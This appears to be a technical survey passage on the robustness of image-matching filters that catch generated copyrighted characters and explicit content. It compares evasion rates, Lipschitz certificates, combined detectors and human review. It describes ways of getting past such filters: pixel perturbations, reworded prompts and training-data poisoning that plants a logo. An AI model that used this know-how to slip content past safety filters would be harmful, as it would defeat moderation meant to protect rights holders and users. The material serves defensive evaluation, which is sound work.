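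钟 (2026), in *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录*, notes that the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and ByteDance had yet to clarify the scope of authorised use, how they would monitor compliance and how they would settle disputes. Monitoring matters most for counting misses. If ByteDance reported only how many pictures it had blocked, the MPA couldn't tell whether the filters were improving or users were asking for more characters. Regular random audits of what the filters passed, with reviewers whom both sides accept, would give the studios an estimate of the miss rate. The audits should also include characters from outside the big studios, because a filter built from Hollywood's reference pictures could do well on studio characters and still miss others, such as the Gruffalo.

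## Evading a filter without changing what people see

For a harm that depends on perception, *evasion* means altering a picture so that a filter stops flagging it while people react to it as before. Suppose 80 percent of viewers recognise Mario in a picture both before and after someone slightly alters its pixels. If the filter flags only the original, the alteration has evaded it. In the reverse error, a change that people don't notice makes a harmless picture score as a match. According to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), researchers showed that it was easy to cause this error in the perceptual hash NeuralHash by making two completely different pictures match.

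The reaction that has to stay the same depends on the harm. Writing "unofficial parody" across a picture of Mario wouldn't stop anyone recognising him, but it might reduce confusion about who made the picture. A filter for confusion should therefore give the new version a lower score, but it would be a mistake for a filter for recognition to do so.

Researchers usually limit how much an image's pixels may change and assume that changes within that limit don't affect what people see. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines evasion of image-matching systems this way. The assumption is reasonable for very small changes but unreliable for larger ones.

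### Who is trying to evade the filter

When content is unrequested, often nobody is trying to evade the filter. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the small changes that defeat neural networks rarely occur by chance. If a filter misses a Mario who appeared on a balloon by accident, a missing reference picture or a badly chosen threshold is a much more likely cause than such a change.

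A user who disguises a request as innocent is an adversary with little control over the pixels, because a hosted service checks the picture before the user receives it and the user can change only the prompt. A long description of Mario may get past a prompt filter, but the output filter then only has to detect an ordinary picture of Mario. Users have more control when they upload a picture for a generator to animate, or post a generated picture on a platform that checks uploads.

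The adversary can also be someone who tampered with the training data, rather than the user. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) found that a model can learn to draw a logo that appears repeatedly in its training pictures, even when no prompt mentions it. Making a filter withstand tiny pixel changes helps little here, because the attack adds a visible logo.

### Why learned metrics are vulnerable

Metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim were trained on ordinary differences between images. The LPIPS dataset includes flaws introduced by neural networks, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, but nobody chose those changes to exploit a metric's mistakes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so it can be altered slightly in far more ways than any dataset can include. A metric can match people's judgments of all the changes in its training data and still respond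 erratically to others.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much small changes to a picture affect DreamSim. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, alters each value by about two-thirds of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changes of at most this size, chosen to mislead DreamSim, raised its average distance between a picture and the altered copy from 0 to about 0.6. They also cut its agreement with people on its own test set from 96.2 to 16.7 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

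Training a model to resist such changes doesn't make it perceive images as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images to those in what models perceive. Even in the most robust models, the two sets of directions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

### A metric that never stretches distances

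A function is *L-Lipschitz* if a change of size e in its input never changes its output by more than L × e. LipSim is a perceptual metric built so that L is 1. It gives each picture x an embedding f(x) of length 1, and the distance from a reference r is

d(x, r) = 1 − f(x) · f(r).

If somebody alters x by δ, which has size e, then

|d(x + δ, r) − d(x, r)| = |(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(r)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ × ‖f(r)‖ ≤ e.

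The first inequality holds because a dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because f is 1-Lipschitz and f(r) has length 1. The distance therefore changes by at most e.

Suppose a filter flags every picture closer than 0.35 to a reference picture of Mario. A picture at distance 0.20 stays flagged after any change smaller than 0.15, including changes nobody has thought of yet. Likewise, a change that small can't cause the filter to flag a harmless picture at distance 0.50.

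Without such a constraint, a tiny change to a picture can move its embedding arbitrarily far, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out. If L were 100, the safe range in the Mario example would shrink from 0.15 to 0.0015. For most networks L is unknown. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper limit, but it is usually far too high. For example, twenty layers that might each double a distance give a limit of more than a million. Designers therefore make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so the product is also 1.

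Brau and colleagues stress that the guarantee means only that the filter's decision is stable, not that the decision is correct. If the metric wrongly gives a picture of Mario a value of 0.50, the filter is guaranteed to keep missing him after any change smaller than 0.15.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim, a 1-Lipschitz network, to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then trained it further on human choices. LipSim agreed with people on 85.6 percent of unaltered test sets, nearly 11 percentage points less than DreamSim. It agreed on 79.8 percent with changes of up to size 1.0. With changes of up to size 3.0, LipSim agreed on 61.8 percent and DreamSim on 0.9 percent.

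Those are results against particular attacks. The researchers also calculated what they could prove. When the metric chooses which of two variants is closer to a picture, its choice is safe against every change smaller than

(difference between the two distances) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖,

where x₀ and x₁ are the variants. If the distances are 0.20 and 0.30 and the variants' embeddings are 0.5 apart, the choice is safe up to 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20. Applying the simple bound to each distance separately would guarantee only 0.05, because it allows one distance to rise by the full amount while the other falls by the full amount.

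A version of LipSim trained for wider safety margins agreed with people on 82.9 percent of unaltered sets. It was provably right on 66.4 percent of sets for changes up to 0.14, 44.9 percent for changes up to 0.28 and 23.5 percent for changes up to 0.42. Its true performance against the worst possible change is between the proved figure and the tested one, because a proof can underestimate it and a test can miss the worst change.

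Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, gave up the proof and lost much less accuracy. They trained CLIP on altered pictures so that its embeddings stayed stable, then trained it on human choices. They tested their metrics and earlier ones on DreamSim's test set:

| Metric | Agreement on unaltered pictures | Agreement after changes up to size 3 | Has a proof |
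|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.9% | No |
| Robust version of LPIPS | 71.6% | 26.9% | No |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 53.1% | Yes, for small changes |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3% | 81.6% | No |

Robust CLIP is clearly the better metric on this evidence, although it loses about one point of ordinary accuracy. It did much worse on the LPIPS dataset, where the same changes cut its agreement from 74.9 to 20.1 percent. A stronger attack could also lower its scores, and nothing limits how far. LipSim's 53.1 percent is below the 61.8 percent that Ghazanfari and colleagues reported for the same size of change, although the two teams may not have tested identical versions.

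*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) tries to add guarantees to existing metrics by adding random noise to a metric's features many times and using the median score. For LPIPS, DreamSim and a third metric, the scores had an average correlation of about 0.9 with people's ratings of image quality. Methods that add noise to the pictures themselves reached at most 0.54, or 0.78 when a program then removed the noise. *FS-IQA* takes about 7.5 seconds per picture with a certificate and 0.04 seconds without one, and it gave no certificate for 1.5 percent of pictures. Its certificate is weaker than LipSim's proof because it uses a linear approximation to relate pixels to features.

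Larger models may reduce the loss of accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and raised provable accuracy on a standard set of photographs by up to 8 points. Someone would still have to adapt these classifiers into a similarity metric. Vision-language models are further from any such guarantee because they rely on attention, which lets each part of an input change how the model weighs the others, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues know of no model of this type with guarantees comparable to those of older designs.

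### Small pixel changes and small visible changes

The range of 0.15 in the Mario example is tiny. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a change of one step out of 255 in about 1 percent of the values. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, few people would notice the boundary moving by one pixel, but this changes 224 pixels completely in all three colour channels. The size of that change is √672, or about 26. The proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the distance moves by at most 26, which is useless because this kind of distance never exceeds 2.

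A new crop or pose changes the pixels far more, but it barely affects whether people think a picture shows Mario. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the most common differences between pictures of the same character.

A wider guarantee wouldn't solve this. Removing a 10 by 10 pixel badge from a car, with each value changing by 0.5, is a change of size 8.7. That is a third of the size of the one-pixel shift, yet it could determine whether people recognise the maker. A metric that ignored every change up to size 26 would also ignore the missing badge. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that pixel distance can be large for a slight rotation and small when somebody removes an important edge.

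In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), participants found the point at which a growing change to a picture became just noticeable. For the same picture, the median pixel distance at that point was more than four times as large for one kind of change as for another, so no single limit on pixel distance would separate visible from invisible changes.

Learned metrics don't fully correct for this. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) found in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* that people began to notice a rotation at about 3.6 degrees and an enlargement at about 3 percent. They then calculated where each metric's score reached the level that people can just notice. For ordinary photographs, LPIPS reached it at 0.15 degrees of rotation and 0.9 percent enlargement, almost the same as plain pixel error. LPIPS did better on small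 images of handwritten digits, but none of the six metrics tested matched people on every kind of change.

Combining several kinds of image features can help a detector recognize cropped or rotated copies, though this has no proven guarantee. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) combines local patches, overall content and texture to detect copies. Its similarity score stayed between 0.75 and 0.97 when the researchers cropped, flipped, partly covered or rotated one picture of a pair, while an older measure of structural similarity fell to 0.21 after a rotation. These altered copies of a single picture are easier to detect than a character in a new pose.

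### Combined detectors

Croce and colleagues tested a filter for sexually explicit pictures by altering such pictures to try to make the filter classify them as harmless. They combined their robust metric with a detector that LAION had used to clean its image collection, and blocked a picture if either flagged it.

| Filter | Explicit pictures caught | Altered explicit pictures caught | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged |
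|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| Both | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% |

The combined filter caught the largest number of altered pictures but wrongly flagged nearly six times as many harmless ones as LAION's detector alone. It was also easier to trick into flagging harmless pictures, because fooling one detector is enough. When the researchers altered harmless pictures to look explicit to the detectors, the combined filter flagged about 91 percent of them.

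The 91.0 percent for explicit pictures also depends on the attacker not knowing the last stage of LAION's detector. An attacker who knew it could defeat that detector every time, and detection would then rely entirely on the robust metric.

### Human review

A change that people can't see doesn't affect a human reviewer, but it is hard to get the altered picture to a reviewer. In another test, Croce and colleagues gave the filter a third category for uncertain pictures, which an operator could send to reviewers.

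| Metric | Altered explicit pictures flagged | Uncertain | Passed | Unaltered harmless pictures marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 5.4% | 10.6% | 84.0% | 7.8% |
| Robust CLIP | 75.0% | 6.4% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP, other training | 65.6% | 29.6% | 4.8% | 11.0% |

With DreamSim, reviewers would never see 84 percent of the altered pictures, because the changes moved them past the uncertain category. With the last metric, only 4.8 percent would escape both the filter and the reviewers, but reviewers would have to check 1,100 of every 10,000 harmless pictures. A random audit of the pictures that passed could find some of the altered pictures that escape.

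### Repeated comparisons

Sun and colleagues compare slightly noisy copies of the two pictures many times and take the majority verdict. If σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of comparisons that match, the verdict is safe against changes smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.23. Unlike LipSim's guarantee, this one has a small chance of being wrong, because p comes from a sample.

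The researchers tested eight perceptual hashes. Attackers with full knowledge of the system evaded the original hashes 98.6 percent of the time, and repeated comparisons cut this to 43.8 percent. The rate fell to 11.8 percent when the researchers also adjusted each reference picture before publishing it. This adjustment can't protect pictures of Mario that have circulated for decades, and it is designed for altered copies of the published picture, not newly generated drawings.

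The full defence made some ordinary changes harder to handle. For SSCD, the copy-detection system, the share of cropped, rotated or otherwise transformed copies that escaped rose from 0.5 to 23.6 percent. An operator worried mainly about accidental content could easily end up with a worse filter. Another hash, C-PDQ, let no attacks through with the defence, but only because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, as it had before.

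Operators need to test the guarantees too, because the software that calculates them can contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in one such program. The program certified a model's answers on 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits as safe against changes up to size 1.58, but the researchers could find changes within that limit that altered nearly all of those answers.
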